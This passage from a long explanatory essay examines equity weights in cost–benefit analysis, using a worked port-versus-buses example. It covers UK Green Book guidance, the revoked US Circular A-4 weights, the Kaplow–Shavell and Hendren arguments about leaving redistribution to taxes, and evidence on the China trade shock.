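Economists estimate η from choices, such as buying insurance or saving, that show how much less an extra pound is worth to people when they have more. Suppose somebody on £30,000 faces a one-in-ten chance of losing £10,000, an expected loss of £1,000. They would pay up to £1,192 for full cover if their η is 1, and up to £1,429 if it is 2, because a higher η means that the value of an extra pound rises faster as their income falls. With saving, a person with a high η prefers steady spending, so a better interest rate does little to make them postpone it. If a rate one percentage point higher raises the yearly growth of their spending by half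 a point, their η is 2.

Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, cites a recent meta-analysis that suggests a range of 1.2 to 2.0 for η. The British figure of 1.3 comes from a review of international evidence. The port fails throughout Acland's range, but at 1.2 it fails by only £78. The case for the buses is much more secure, since they come first at any η above about 0.63. An advisor should report both facts, because a minister might otherwise think the two verdicts are equally reliable.

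Better data would narrow the range but leave some doubt. Insurance choices may reflect caution about well-being itself, which was Sen's point against Harsanyi. They also show how the value of money changes within one person's life, while a weight compares different people. The formula connects the two by assuming that everyone has the same curve.

The formula also produces extreme weights for very low and very high incomes. At η = 1.3, a household on £3,000 has a weight of 20, and one on £1 million has a weight of about 0.01. Acland, an economist at Berkeley, worries about a "tyranny of the poor", in which effects on the very poorest outweigh effects on everyone else. He and his co-author David Greenberg recommended limiting the weights, and he uses a maximum of 5 and a minimum of 0.2. In his US data, about 85 per cent of households have incomes to which neither limit applies.

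He admits that the limits are arbitrary, but points out that economists know little about the value of money at incomes outside them. An analyst could also mistake a wealthy household with one bad year for a destitute one. Still, with a limit of 5, taking £500 from a household on £3,000 counts no more than taking it from one on £8,700. An advisor could show the result with and without the limits whenever a policy affects people that poor.

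### Weights in British appraisal

The Green Book tells British analysts to adjust household incomes for household size before applying the formula, since a single person lives better on a given income than a family of four. Analysts who use weights must present the weighted estimates alongside the unweighted ones. A minister choosing between the port and the buses would therefore see all four totals, and could learn that the port brings in more money while the buses do more good per pound. The guidance leaves the final judgement to decision makers, who must also consider risks, effects on the public finances and benefits that nobody can express in money.

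Calculating a weighted total requires information about who ends up with a project's benefits, which an unweighted total does not need. In May 2026 the Department for Transport published *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal*, a study by the consultancy Systra and the Institute for Transport Studies. It reviews the department's method for applying weights and considers how benefits in one market pass through to others.

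Rent increases can shift benefits from passengers to their landlords. Suppose the richest household owns the poorest household's home and raises the rent by £500 a year once the buses are running. The poorest household then gains £300 instead of £800, and the richest loses £100 instead of £600. The unweighted total is still £500, but the weighted total drops from about £2,130 to about £1,010. An advisor that assigned the benefits to passengers and ignored the rent increase would report a weighted total more than twice the correct one.

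Acland describes further errors that arise when analysts have data only on broad income groups. One is to calculate a single weight at the middle of each group. If half of a group's households have £10,000 and the other half £20,000, the British formula gives a weight of 2.46 at the midpoint, but the households' weights average 2.93. Other errors work in the opposite direction. Using income before taxes and benefits makes poor households look poorer than they are and rich ones richer, which exaggerates the differences between their weights. Acland prefers to use data on individual households.

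### The American experiment

US federal agencies analyse proposed regulations under Circular A-4, a document from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB revised it in November 2023, for the first time in 20 years, and recommended weights based on the same formula, with η = 1.4. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) explains that agencies could choose whether to use weights and could treat the weighted total as their main estimate, but still had to report the unweighted one. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024.

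The revision lasted less than a year after that. *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Trump's executive order of 31 January, required OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB issued the memorandum that did so on 12 February, according to the White House's list. On 8 April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025), by OMB director Russell Vought, also revoked the companion guidance on federal programmes, which had contained the same weights.

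Agencies had little time to try the method. Acland took part in what he describes as the first weighted analysis in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It accompanied a proposal by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Testing Methods for Detecting and Identifying Asbestos in Talc-Containing Cosmetic Products*, published on 27 December 2024. In its main estimate, the FDA put the rule's costs at about $3.5 million a year and the benefits it could express in money at only $60,000. No plausible set of weights could make those benefits exceed the costs. The case for the rule depended on preventing cancers, but the FDA lacked the data to estimate how many. The FDA withdrew the proposal in November 2025, saying it needed to consider the public comments further.

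Acland used household purchase records to compare the consumers who would pay higher prices for these products with those who would benefit. Weighting multiplied consumers' costs by 1.96 but their benefits by only 1.40, because the costs fell more heavily on poorer buyers. If the benefits were $10 million and the costs $9 million, the rule would pass without weights but fail by about $3.6 million with them. So weights can count against a regulation that protects consumers, and they can matter even when the same broad group pays and benefits.

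In another case, equity weights made little difference. For a proposed rule to protect workers from heat, the unweighted benefits were $9.2 billion and the costs $7.8 billion. Acland had expected weights to strengthen the case considerably, because he thought of the workers as poor and the firms' owners as rich. Weighting raised the ratio of benefits to costs only from 1.18 to 1.29. Many of the workers were not especially poor, and he estimated that consumers would bear about 44 per cent of the cost through higher prices. His results suggest that an advisor should calculate the weighted total rather than guess how weights will change it.

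### Does weighting hide efficiency?

OMB sent its draft to nine peer reviewers in 2023, and most disliked its approach to weights. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University who specialises in the value of safety, wanted OMB to delete the whole section on weighting. Viscusi (2025) argues in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* that the weights would stop cost–benefit analysis from serving as a test of efficiency.

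Another reviewer, Glenn Blomquist, compiled the nine opinions in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025). By his reading, eight wanted the unweighted estimate to remain the main one, and the ninth, Christina Romer, didn't address the point directly. Kenneth Gillingham strongly supported letting agencies use weights, but only in an analysis that accompanied the standard one.

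The reviewers had practical reasons. Blomquist argued that analysts know less about who gains and loses than about the overall total, so combining the two makes the result less reliable. Joseph Aldy feared that a weighted total would be a "black box", from which nobody could tell whether a rule helped the poorest tenth of households. Scott Farrow noted that a money transfer generally nets out to zero only when η is zero. In the three-household example, moving £100 from the richest household to the poorest scores +£222 with the British weights. The transfer would still pass if £90 were lost on the way.

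A utilitarian who accepts η = 1.3 has to accept that last result when the only alternative is to leave the money where it is. The result is uncomfortable, and many economists would redistribute through taxes and benefits instead. If there is a less wasteful way to help the poorest household, the advisor should include it among the options, and it will score higher with the same weights.

Acland answers the broader objection by arguing that weights remove a bias from the unweighted total, which counts poorer people's gains for less because they can't offer as much money. Weights would not have hidden the efficiency figures, because agencies had to publish both totals. Blomquist and Aldy have a good case for showing the details, and Acland's talc results came from that kind of detail. Their objections are less helpful to an advisor that has to recommend one option, since in the example the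 unweighted total favours the port and the weighted total favours the buses.

Former presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and editors of its journal also doubted that agencies could do the work, writing to OMB in 2023 that most lacked the experience and tools. Acland, who spent a year at the FDA, replies that economists there had the necessary skills. For the heat rule, he needed several thousand weather files and a program in a language he didn't know. He had ChatGPT write the program, which took hours to debug but saved him from learning the language. The remaining difficulty is making judgements, such as whether shareholders in one industry resemble shareholders in general.

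### Weights that society never chose

Viscusi also objects that neither economists nor policymakers agree on any set of weights. Joseph Cordes, another reviewer, called weighting inherently subjective and wanted to leave it to decision makers and the political process. Blomquist thought cost–benefit analysis had survived under presidents of both parties because people trusted it to be objective, and he worried that weights would push analysts to act more like members of the administration's team. The quick reversal in 2025 shows how easily a set of weights can be undone when one administration adopts it alone.

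Defenders can reply that a weight of 1 for everybody is also a choice. OMB called the standard results "traditionally weighted", and Romer thought a label of that kind more accurate than "unweighted". Defenders can also say that η comes from evidence, so it is no more a matter of taste than an estimate of traffic. Viscusi answers that the evidence gives the shape of each person's utility curve but not its scale, which is the same problem as with Diana's well-being numbers in the first section.

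He is right, and the assumption that everyone has the same curve is partly an ethical one. However, his point counts equally against treating the unweighted total as a measure of welfare, because that requires a dollar to be worth the same to everyone. If the unweighted total measures only what people would pay, the objection doesn't apply, but then the total can't show which policy is better for them.

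The two sides are closer on what agencies should publish. Viscusi wanted OMB to define standard income groups and have every agency report its results for them, and Romer asked for costs and benefits by group before any weights were applied. With a table of these figures, a new government or a sceptical reader could apply a different η in minutes. An advisor that provides one avoids much of the trouble Circular A-4 had, because the advisor's analysis remains usable when the weights change.

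### Equal lives and unequal dollars

The most technical objection to equity weights is that US agencies already favour the poor by valuing everyone's safety at the same population average, as Viscusi and Aldy both pointed out. According to figures Viscusi cites, that average is 1.9 times the value that workers at the 10th percentile of income place on their own safety, and 1.4 times the value at the 25th percentile.

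An agency that weights costs by income but gives every life the same value seems to treat costs and benefits differently. If it also weights lives by income, then at η = 1.4 saving someone on half the median income counts about seven times as much as saving someone on twice the median, which hardly anyone wants.

In the final circular, OMB told agencies not to apply income weights to these uniform values, because the values already had the weights built in. The argument takes one line of algebra. Suppose that the amount people would pay for safety rises with income to the power e. Multiplying each person's own value by their weight gives, relative to somebody on the median income,

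(y / r)^e × (r / y)^η = (y / r)^(e−η).

If e and η are equal, the result is 1 for everyone, so an agency that weighted each person's own value would get a uniform value.

However, e may well be lower than 1.4. Viscusi notes that the Department of Transportation uses 1.0. With that value, consistent weighting would value the safety of a person on half the median income at 2^0.4, or about 1.3, times the uniform figure. So the inconsistency is real, but correcting it would favour the poor more than OMB did.

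Using the same value per life for everyone can make a rule appear beneficial when it leaves a poorer person worse off. For example, a rule might reduce the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for someone on half the median income, who pays the full cost of $80. At the standard $10 million per life, the benefit is $100, so the rule has a net benefit of $20. But if willingness to pay is proportional to income (e = 1), the person would pay only $50 for the reduction and so loses $30. An equity weight with η = 1.4 would multiply either net figure by 2.64, so it would enlarge the apparent gain if the standard value were used.

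| Method | Benefit | Cost | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's own valuation | $50 | $80 | no |
| Uniform value, no weights | $100 | $80 | yes |
| Uniform value, weight on both | $264 | $211 | yes |
| Uniform value, weight on cost only | $100 | $211 | no |
| Own valuation, weight on both | $132 | $211 | no |

The rule passes under current US practice, although the person it is meant to help would rather keep the money. Weighting both sides repeats the mistake, because it applies a second income adjustment to a value that already contains one. OMB's method, in the fourth row, produces the same result as the fully consistent method in the last row. But it understates the benefit, which would matter if someone else were paying. If a person on the median income paid $120 for the same improvement in safety, the rule would pass under consistent weighting (a benefit of $132 against a cost of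 $120) and fail under OMB's method ($100 against $120).

An advisor can therefore value lives equally and still weight costs, as long as it doesn't weight the uniform value a second time and checks whether a higher value for poor people's safety would change the result. The Green Book makes a similar distinction when discounting future benefits. It discounts most at 3.5 per cent a year at first, but health and life at 1.5 per cent, because people value an extra pound less as they get richer but value an extra year of life no less.

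### The cost of a tonne of carbon

Differences in income are much larger between countries than within them, so equity weights have a large effect on the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Suppose, for illustration, that a tonne does $40 of damage in a rich country, where people have $80,000 a year, and $40 in a poor country, where they have $8,000. With η = 1.4, a dollar is worth about 25 times as much in the poor country.

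| Weights | Damage in rich country | Damage in poor country | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Reference income $80,000 | $40 | $1,005 | $1,045 |
| Reference income $8,000 | $1.60 | $40 | $42 |

The reference income, which made no difference to the ranking of the port and the buses, now changes the weighted figure by a factor of 25. The two weighted figures measure the same harm in different units. If the rich country pays to cut emissions, its dollars are the right unit, and cutting a tonne is worthwhile at any cost up to $1,045. If the poor country pays, the limit is $42. An advisor would recommend far too little action if it compared the $42 figure with costs in the rich country, and far too much if it compared the $1,045 figure with costs in the poor country.

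The timing of the damage has the opposite effect, because much of it comes later, when people may be richer. Suppose all of it occurs in 50 years and incomes in both countries grow by 2 per cent a year until then. People will have about 2.7 times their present incomes, and each dollar of damage will matter only a quarter as much. The cost to today's rich country falls from $1,045 to about $260 per tonne, before any discount for the delay itself. Some discount rates, including the standard British one, already allow for rising incomes. An analyst who used such a rate and also based the weights on future incomes would count the same growth twice.

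A prioritarian gives future people even less weight if they will be better off than people today. *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (2022) accordingly finds that, under the usual assumptions in climate economics, prioritarians tend to favour more lenient climate policies than utilitarians who don't discount future well-being. The difference shrinks if climate change could be catastrophic for future generations, or for the poorest people in them, because they might then be worse off than the people who would pay to prevent it.

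## Whether fairness should be left to the tax system

Many economists who dislike equity weights still want to help the poor. They think taxes and benefits are the cheapest way to do this, so the rest of government should choose whatever brings the largest unweighted gain. If they are right, an advisor should recommend the port even to a government that cares a great deal about the poorest household.

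### Build the port and tax back the gains

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design*, proved a version of this claim. In their model, the government can observe people's incomes, but not their abilities or how hard they work. It can use almost any SWF, from the utilitarian sum to maximin. Each programme has a total benefit B and a cost C, and gives a benefit b(z) to a person with income z.

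Suppose the tax on income z would be T(z) without the programme. The government introduces the programme and raises the tax to T(z) + b(z), which takes back exactly what each person gained. People are as well off as before at every income they might choose to earn, so they have no reason to work more or less. The extra tax raises B and the programme costs C, so the treasury is left with B − C.

The government could do this with any programme. The programme with the largest B − C leaves the most money, however it divides its benefits between rich and poor. So if a government can reach a distribution with a less efficient programme, it can reach the same one with a more efficient programme and have money left over.

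In the three-household example, the government could build the port and change taxes so that each household is as well off as the buses would have made it.

| | Bus network | Port | Tax change | Port with tax change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | +£800 | −£500 | +£1,300 | +£800 |
| Middle | +£300 | £0 | +£300 | +£300 |
| Richest | −£600 | +£4,000 | −£4,600 | −£600 |
| Treasury | £0 | £0 | +£3,000 | +£3,000 |

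If the treasury then gives each household £1,000, all three do better than they would with the buses, and better than they do now. Both the tax change and the buses reduce the reward for earning more. With either policy, a household whose income rose from £15,000 to £90,000 would give up £1,400, because it would lose £600 instead of gaining £800.

### The double distortion

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, applied similar reasoning to legal rules. Suppose high earners pay income tax at 30 per cent, and an inefficient legal rule moves a further 1 per cent of their income to the poor. High earners then lose 31 cents of each extra dollar, as they would with an efficient rule and a 31 per cent tax. The effect on work is identical, but the inefficient rule also distorts the activity it regulates. Economists call this the double-distortion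 argument.

Their main example is about accidents. Under an efficient rule, everyone who causes an accident pays for the harm, and each person's expected accident costs are $1,000 a year. A court could instead charge rich people more than the harm they cause and poor people less, so that expected costs range from $500 for someone with no income to $2,000 for someone on $100,000. The income tax takes 20 per cent of income above $10,000 and pays people below that level 20 per cent of the shortfall.

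| Income | Accident costs + tax, redistributive rule | Accident costs + tax, efficient rule | Total in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500 − $2,000 | $1,000 − $2,500 | −$1,500 |
| $50,000 | $1,250 + $8,000 | $1,000 + $8,250 | $9,250 |
| $100,000 | $2,000 + $18,000 | $1,000 + $19,000 | $20,000 |

Under the efficient rule, the government raises the tax rate to 21.5 per cent and increases the payment to people with no income. Everyone pays the same total as before and keeps the same share of each extra dollar. If incomes are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, the average tax payment rises from $8,000 to $8,250. The extra $250 was previously lost because the redistributive rule made rich people too careful and poor people not careful enough.

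Weisbach (2024) points out in *Redistribution with Political Constraints* that the proof doesn't depend on counting distortions. The proof shows that a tax change can produce the same result as the redistributive rule with money left over, which the government can use to make everyone better off. A prioritarian therefore has no more reason than a utilitarian to resist the conclusion, as long as the assumptions hold.

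### If nobody changes the tax

The most obvious assumption is that the tax change happens. Without it, the poorest household loses £500 and the treasury never receives the £3,000. Hylland and Zeckhauser knew that real governments make decisions one at a time. They wrote that if decisions about taxes and programmes were completely independent, a group that wanted to help the poor should pursue that aim in both.

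Kaplow and Shavell reply that courts are unlikely to redistribute much without legislators noticing. A legislature that has settled on a distribution of income may then use taxes to cancel the effect of a redistributive rule, leaving only the waste the rule causes. Favouring the poor in the choice of projects therefore achieves nothing if taxes respond fully, but ignoring the poor does lasting harm if taxes don't respond.

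The direct evidence is thin and mixed. In *Is Efficiency Biased?*, Zachary Liscow cites his own research on US court orders that raised school funding, mostly to the benefit of the poor. States did not offset the gains through taxes or other spending, even decades later. But he also cites a study of court orders on prisons, which states seem to have paid for by cutting programmes for people on low incomes. Both studies concern court orders and state budgets, so they are an uncertain guide to how a national government would respond to a port.

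Weisbach, looking at the whole federal system, argues that taxes need to respond only to the combined effect of all legal and economic changes. Many of these changes cancel out, so he doesn't expect a separate tax change for each rule. US taxes and transfers have changed often and become markedly more progressive over several decades, which he finds "strongly suggestive" of the required response. He is answering Alex Raskolnikov, who surveyed legal changes since about 1990 and concluded that many had hurt the poor without any offsetting change in income tax. Greater progressivity is compatible with both accounts, because it doesn't show how taxes would have changed if the laws had been more favourable to the poor.

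Voters may also prefer to help the poor through policies other than taxes. Liscow (2022), in *Redistribution for Realists*, argues that people form their views on different policies separately. Many dislike redistributing through taxes but will support it in housing or transport. Hylland and Zeckhauser had already noted that a campaigner might win a housing subsidy for poor families more easily than a cash grant.

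Weisbach thinks legal rules should stay efficient even if taxes fail to respond. Once officials are allowed to tilt rules towards the poor, their successors may tilt them towards the rich. Suppose one government adopts rules that move £100 million to the poor and waste £20 million, and the next adds rules elsewhere that move £80 million back and waste another £20 million. The poor gain £20 million overall, while £40 million is wasted. He adds that tax-writing institutions are much better equipped than courts and agencies to design redistribution.

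This is a serious reason to be wary of discretion, though the costs only accumulate if the second government keeps the first one's rules. It is a weaker reason to use the unweighted total, which can favour the rich without anybody intending it.

### Who gets the park?

Liscow imagines a city that can build neighbourhood parks for $1 million each. Residents of a rich neighbourhood would pay $2 million for one, and residents of a poor neighbourhood only $500,000, although a park would add the same amount to well-being in each. Under unweighted analysis, the city should build a park only in the rich neighbourhood, and the method does not require that neighbourhood to pay for it.

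He calls such policies rich-biased, meaning that richer people receive more of the good because they would pay more for it. Policies that provide cleaner air, safer roads and faster journeys are usually rich-biased. When he wrote in 2018, the US Department of Transportation valued an hour saved on intercity trips by air or high-speed rail more highly than an hour saved on other surface transport, because the passengers had higher incomes. Applicants for some federal grants had to use these values, which gave airport projects an advantage over bus projects.

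Some efficient policies don't favour the rich. If a factory's smoke forces a laundromat to buy a $10,000 air purifier, the owner would pay up to $10,000 to stop the smoke, whether rich or poor. Liscow calls such policies neutral and accepts that their gains and losses might even out over time. He would abandon the efficient choice only where a policy is rich-biased and its effects are likely to last. In those cases, he would treat rich and poor alike.

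Choi (2023), in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, objects that critics usually overlook who pays for a policy. A policy that benefits the rich is hardly biased if the rich also pay for it. In the park example, charging the rich neighbourhood would leave its residents $1 million better off and cost the poor neighbourhood nothing. If the neighbourhoods split the cost equally, the poor one would pay $500,000 for a park on the other side of town.

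Choi is right that the spending alone doesn't settle who gains. But policy analysts mostly leave aside the question of who ultimately pays, as Kamin (2026) observes in *Distribution Reimagined*, so we often don't know who gains. Some benefits also involve no public money. If a regulator lets a factory pollute the poorer of two districts because its residents are willing to pay less for clean air, the richer district benefits, but there is no public spending to charge it for.

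### Losses that income doesn't reveal

Even a willing government can't use income tax to compensate people whose losses have little to do with their income. Suppose the poorest household in the example stands for ten households on £15,000, and lorries from the port pass only one of their houses. The noise is as bad for that household as losing £5,000 a year. The average loss is still £500. A £500 tax credit for everyone on £15,000 restores the average, but it leaves one household £4,500 down and the other nine £500 better off. With logarithmic utility, the group's total well-being still falls. To protect the household through income tax alone, the government would have to give £5,000 to all ten, spending £50,000 to make up a £5,000 loss.

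The tax system does a little better when people lose wages. At a 20 per cent tax rate, a docker whose pay falls by £5,000 automatically pays £1,000 less tax, but bears the other £4,000 of the loss. A tax schedule based on this year's income treats the docker like anyone else who earns the same lower wage.

Hylland and Zeckhauser say their result does not cover cases where people on the same income fare differently. In those cases, a government that dislikes inequality should accept a smaller total benefit in return for a more even spread within each income group. They add that if two programmes have similar total benefits and each reaches only half of every income group, the government may do better to choose the one that mainly benefits the rich. Unequal benefits are like a gamble, and rich people can bear the risk more easily. The tax system can then correct the balance between rich and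 poor.

Kaplow and Shavell accept that a few people might lose from their proposed switch, but expect legal rules to be no more accurate than taxes. A rule that favours plaintiffs helps the poor only where plaintiffs are poorer than defendants. This is a fair objection to rules meant to redistribute income, but it doesn't apply to a noise limit near the port or a payment to the household beside the road. Liscow (2014), in *Reducing Inequality on the Cheap*, argues that legal rules should sometimes consider characteristics other than income that the tax system is poorly equipped to reach.

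### Tastes that differ between rich and poor

The argument for relying on income tax is simplest when people differ only in how much they can earn. Suppose instead that two people each earn £30,000, one by working full time and the other by working two days a week at a much higher wage. An income tax treats them identically. If people with high earning power who work little tend to own boats, a tax on boats would, on average, take more from them than from people who earn the same income at a lower wage.

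Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge a related exception. Taxing goods that people use with leisure, or subsidising goods that replace it, can reduce how much income tax discourages work. They stress that this does not generally justify favouring the poor, because the exception depends on how an activity affects work, not on whether rich people enjoy it.

*Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) studies people who differ in both earning ability and tastes. It finds that a government with an optimal income tax should still leave goods markets alone if the differences in taste meet certain conditions. Differences in taste therefore do not by themselves justify price controls or benefits in kind, though some patterns of taste may.

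*When Should the Legal System Help Redistribute Income?* adds tax evasion and the poor visibility of legal rules to the list of exceptions. If people don't notice that a legal rule takes more from them as they earn more, the rule may discourage work less than a tax would. Kaplow and Shavell doubt that this favours legal rules, since people who misjudge the cost might just as easily overestimate it.

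These exceptions matter most to someone designing taxes or price rules. For an advisor comparing a port with a bus network, they probably matter less than whether the tax change will happen and whether it can reach the people who lose.

### What it costs to move a dollar

In Hylland and Zeckhauser's proof, anyone who came to earn £90,000 would gain £4,000 from the port. The port therefore adds an incentive to earn more, which the new tax only cancels. But the £4,000 might instead go to one family because it owns land by the harbour, whatever it earns. Recovering the money through income tax would then discourage work, with no added incentive from the port to offset this. Hylland and Zeckhauser note that their proof fails in a similar case, when benefits depend on ability instead of income.

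Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, puts a price on this effect. His weight for income y is the cost to the government of giving one more dollar to people who earn about y:

g(y) = 1 + FE(y),

where FE, the fiscal externality, is the cost that arises because people change how much they earn. If nobody responded to taxes, every weight would be 1 and the unweighted total would be correct.

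A tax cut at one income level attracts people from both sides. Some who earn less work harder to reach it, and some who earn more ease off. At high incomes there are more people just below any given level than just above it, so earnings rise overall and the government recovers part of the cost. At low incomes the balance is reversed. Hendren writes this part of the fiscal externality as

−ε × τ/(1 − τ) × α.

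Here τ is the tax rate on an extra dollar, and ε is the percentage by which earnings rise when people keep 1 per cent more of each extra dollar. The number α describes the shape of the income distribution around y, and is positive where the number of people falls quickly as income rises. For example, ε = 0.3, τ = 0.44 and α = 1.5 give a weight of about 0.65. The full formula also allows for people who start or stop working, and for people who work less because they feel richer.

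Hendren used all US income tax returns for 2012 to measure the income distribution and tax rates, and took estimates of how people respond to taxes from earlier studies. He found that α changes from negative to positive at an income of about $43,000. The weights fall from about 1.15 at the bottom to 0.65 at the top. Taking a dollar's worth of welfare from the top can therefore provide about 57 cents' worth at the bottom, while taking a dollar's worth from the bottom can provide $1.77 worth at the top. The gap between the weights is larger if people respond more strongly to taxes.

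The next table applies these weights to the three households, giving the middle one a weight of 1. The American numbers are only an illustration.

| Weights | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Port | Bus network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | +£3,500 | +£500 |
| Hendren's | 1.15 | 1 | 0.65 | +£2,025 | +£830 |
| British equity weights | 2.46 | 1 | 0.24 | −£272 | +£2,126 |

Hendren's weights reduce the port's advantage over the buses but don't reverse it. If the government built the port and used taxes to make every household as well off as the buses would have, it would have about £1,200 left instead of £3,000. Hendren's weight measures how much it costs to get a pound to someone, whereas an equity weight based on η measures how much good the pound does them.

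Hendren's method is a more realistic version of the Kaldor–Hicks test, and he recognises that a policy that passes still leaves some people worse off unless the government makes the transfers. If a policy affects people on the same income differently, his test has to use the worst result at each income level, so the household beside the road causes the same difficulty as before. The weights are also accurate only for small changes, and they differ between countries.

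### Reading a government's values from its taxes

The same numbers can also be used to infer a government's values, if we assume it has set its taxes to maximise some SWF. A further $1 of spending must then do equal good, by that SWF's standard, at every income, or the government could do better by moving money from one group to another. So if a dollar costs the government $1.15 to deliver at the bottom and $0.65 at the top, the government must value a dollar at the bottom 1.77 times as much as a dollar at the top. Economists call this the inverse-optimum method, because they start from the taxes and work back to the values that would justify them. Bas Jacobs and colleagues have used it to study the values of Dutch political parties.

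An advisor that takes its weights from the tax schedule in this way can claim to follow choices that elected politicians have already made, but only if they chose the schedule to express their view of fairness. Lobbying, old compromises and mistakes about how people respond to taxes also shape a tax schedule, and the advisor would treat the effects of all of these as values.

In the example above, with ε = 0.3 and α = 1.5, a marginal rate of 44 per cent gave rich people a weight of about 0.65. If they persuaded the government to cut their rate to 20 per cent, their weight would rise to about 0.89. The advisor would then give more weight to their gains when choosing roads and parks, because they had won a tax cut. If a government taxed nobody's earnings and paid no income-related benefits, everyone's weight would be 1, even if the government were a dictatorship that cared nothing for the poor.

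Even if a tax schedule is unjust, the weights can still measure what it costs to move another dollar between income groups. A utilitarian can compare them with equity weights to judge the schedule itself. The poorest household's weight is 1.77 times the richest's on Hendren's figures and about ten times on the British ones. A utilitarian who accepted both sets of figures would conclude that taxes should redistribute much more.

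### A ministry that cannot set taxes

Suppose a transport ministry with no say over taxes asks an advisor to choose between the port and the buses. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning favours the port. They would still want the advisor to report who gains and loses, since tax policymakers need to know. Weisbach would give similar advice even if he expected no tax change. Hendren's weights also rank the port first, but this means only that the port could make everyone better off if combined with the right transfers.

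Liscow's test doesn't clearly favour the buses either. The port's effects are all in money, and rich and poor people value a pound of income at a pound, so the choice is neutral by his definition. He would have a stronger objection if the port's benefits were faster journeys that the ministry valued more highly for richer travellers. A utilitarian or prioritarian who expects no tax change has a simpler reason to choose the buses, which do more good under existing taxes.

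The advisor can treat this disagreement as a question about probability. With η = 1.3, the port has the higher expected utility only if the government is at least 41 per cent likely to make the tax change and share out the £3,000. If the tax change discourages work and reduces the sum to about £1,200, the required probability rises to around 60 per cent. A finance minister's written commitment might justify assuming a probability that high, but the mere possibility of a tax change does not. Even a certain change in income tax would not be enough for a household that loses out by living beside the lorry route, so the ministry would have to reduce the noise or pay the household directly.

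## What happened when cost–benefit analysis ignored losers

Governments have often approved a policy because its total gains looked large, and then failed to compensate the losers. Judging policies by an unweighted total can cause this, but so can a wrong forecast, and politicians may go ahead whatever their analysts write. One way to separate these causes is to suppose the forecast had been right. If the policy would still have passed and the losers would still have gone uncompensated, the use of an unweighted total is at least partly at fault.

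### The forecast for trade with China

In December 1998 the US Trade Representative asked the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency, how the American economy would change if China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). The commission's *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China's Accession* (1999), completed nine months later, used a model of world trade to compare the 1998 economy with the same economy after the tariff cuts China had offered.

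| Effect of China's tariff cuts on the United States | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Household welfare | +$3.3 billion |
| GDP | +$1.7 billion |
| Exports to China | +10.1% |
| Imports from China | +6.9% |
| Wages, skilled and less skilled | change below 0.05% |
| Output of footwear and leather | −1.9% |
| Output of clothing | −1.2% |
| Output of textiles | −0.5% |

The economists expected small effects because China was cutting its tariffs and the United States was not. They also modelled the end of American quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing, and put the gain at about $2.4 billion in 2006. They expected clothing workers to suffer most from this change, mainly after 2004, but lacked the data to estimate how many would lose their jobs.

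The household welfare figure is a single total for the whole country. A reader of the assessment in 1999 could learn that shoemaking would shrink by about 2 per cent, but not which towns made the shoes or what the shoemakers earned. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, was much gloomier. It calculated that trade with China had eliminated a net 880,000 manufacturing jobs by 1999, and warned that accession would severely depress manufacturing employment. Many economists distrusted its way of converting imports into lost jobs, but the institute was right that accession would reduce manufacturing employment.

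American imports from China rose from about $100 billion in 2000 to more than $320 billion in 2007. Comparing this rise with the forecast of 6.9 per cent is not quite fair, because the forecast covered only the effect of China's tariff cuts, and Chinese industry was growing fast anyway. But the model also left out the threat of higher American tariffs, which accession removed. Before accession, low American tariffs on Chinese goods had depended on a yearly renewal, and they would have jumped without it. In *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2016), Justin Pierce and Peter Schott linked much of the fall in factory jobs after 2001 to the end of that threat, which had discouraged firms from moving production to China.

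So the forecast was poor. Congress also had diplomatic reasons for voting for permanent trade relations in 2000, and a cost–benefit total did not decide the vote. The more telling question is what a correct forecast would have shown.

### What happened to the workers

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson published the first widely read estimates of how Chinese imports affected local employment in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties where people both live and work. A zone that made furniture or toys was much more exposed to Chinese competition than one that made aircraft. Imports can also rise for American reasons, such as a local boom, so they used the growth of Chinese sales to eight other rich countries to isolate the part that came from China. They found that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker lowered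 the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. They attributed roughly a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2016) put the total loss between 1999 and 2011 at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses.

Critics have disputed the size of the effect. The American Enterprise Institute's *You Autor Know* compares two zones whose exposure differs by a typical amount (one standard deviation). The 2013 estimates imply a gap of 1,677 manufacturing jobs between them by 2007, and a re-estimate by Jakubik and Stolzenburg implies 1,477. The smaller figure would not change the overall conclusion much.

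Economists had expected displaced workers to find other work or move away. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) followed the places exposed to Chinese competition until 2019, about nine years after it stopped intensifying. They estimate that this competition lowered the share of the population in manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, or 55 per cent of the observed fall. About 86 per cent of this loss was matched by a fall in the share of people with any job. Among people born in the United States, only those aged 25 to 39 left the affected areas in noticeable numbers. Government transfers replaced very little of the lost income.

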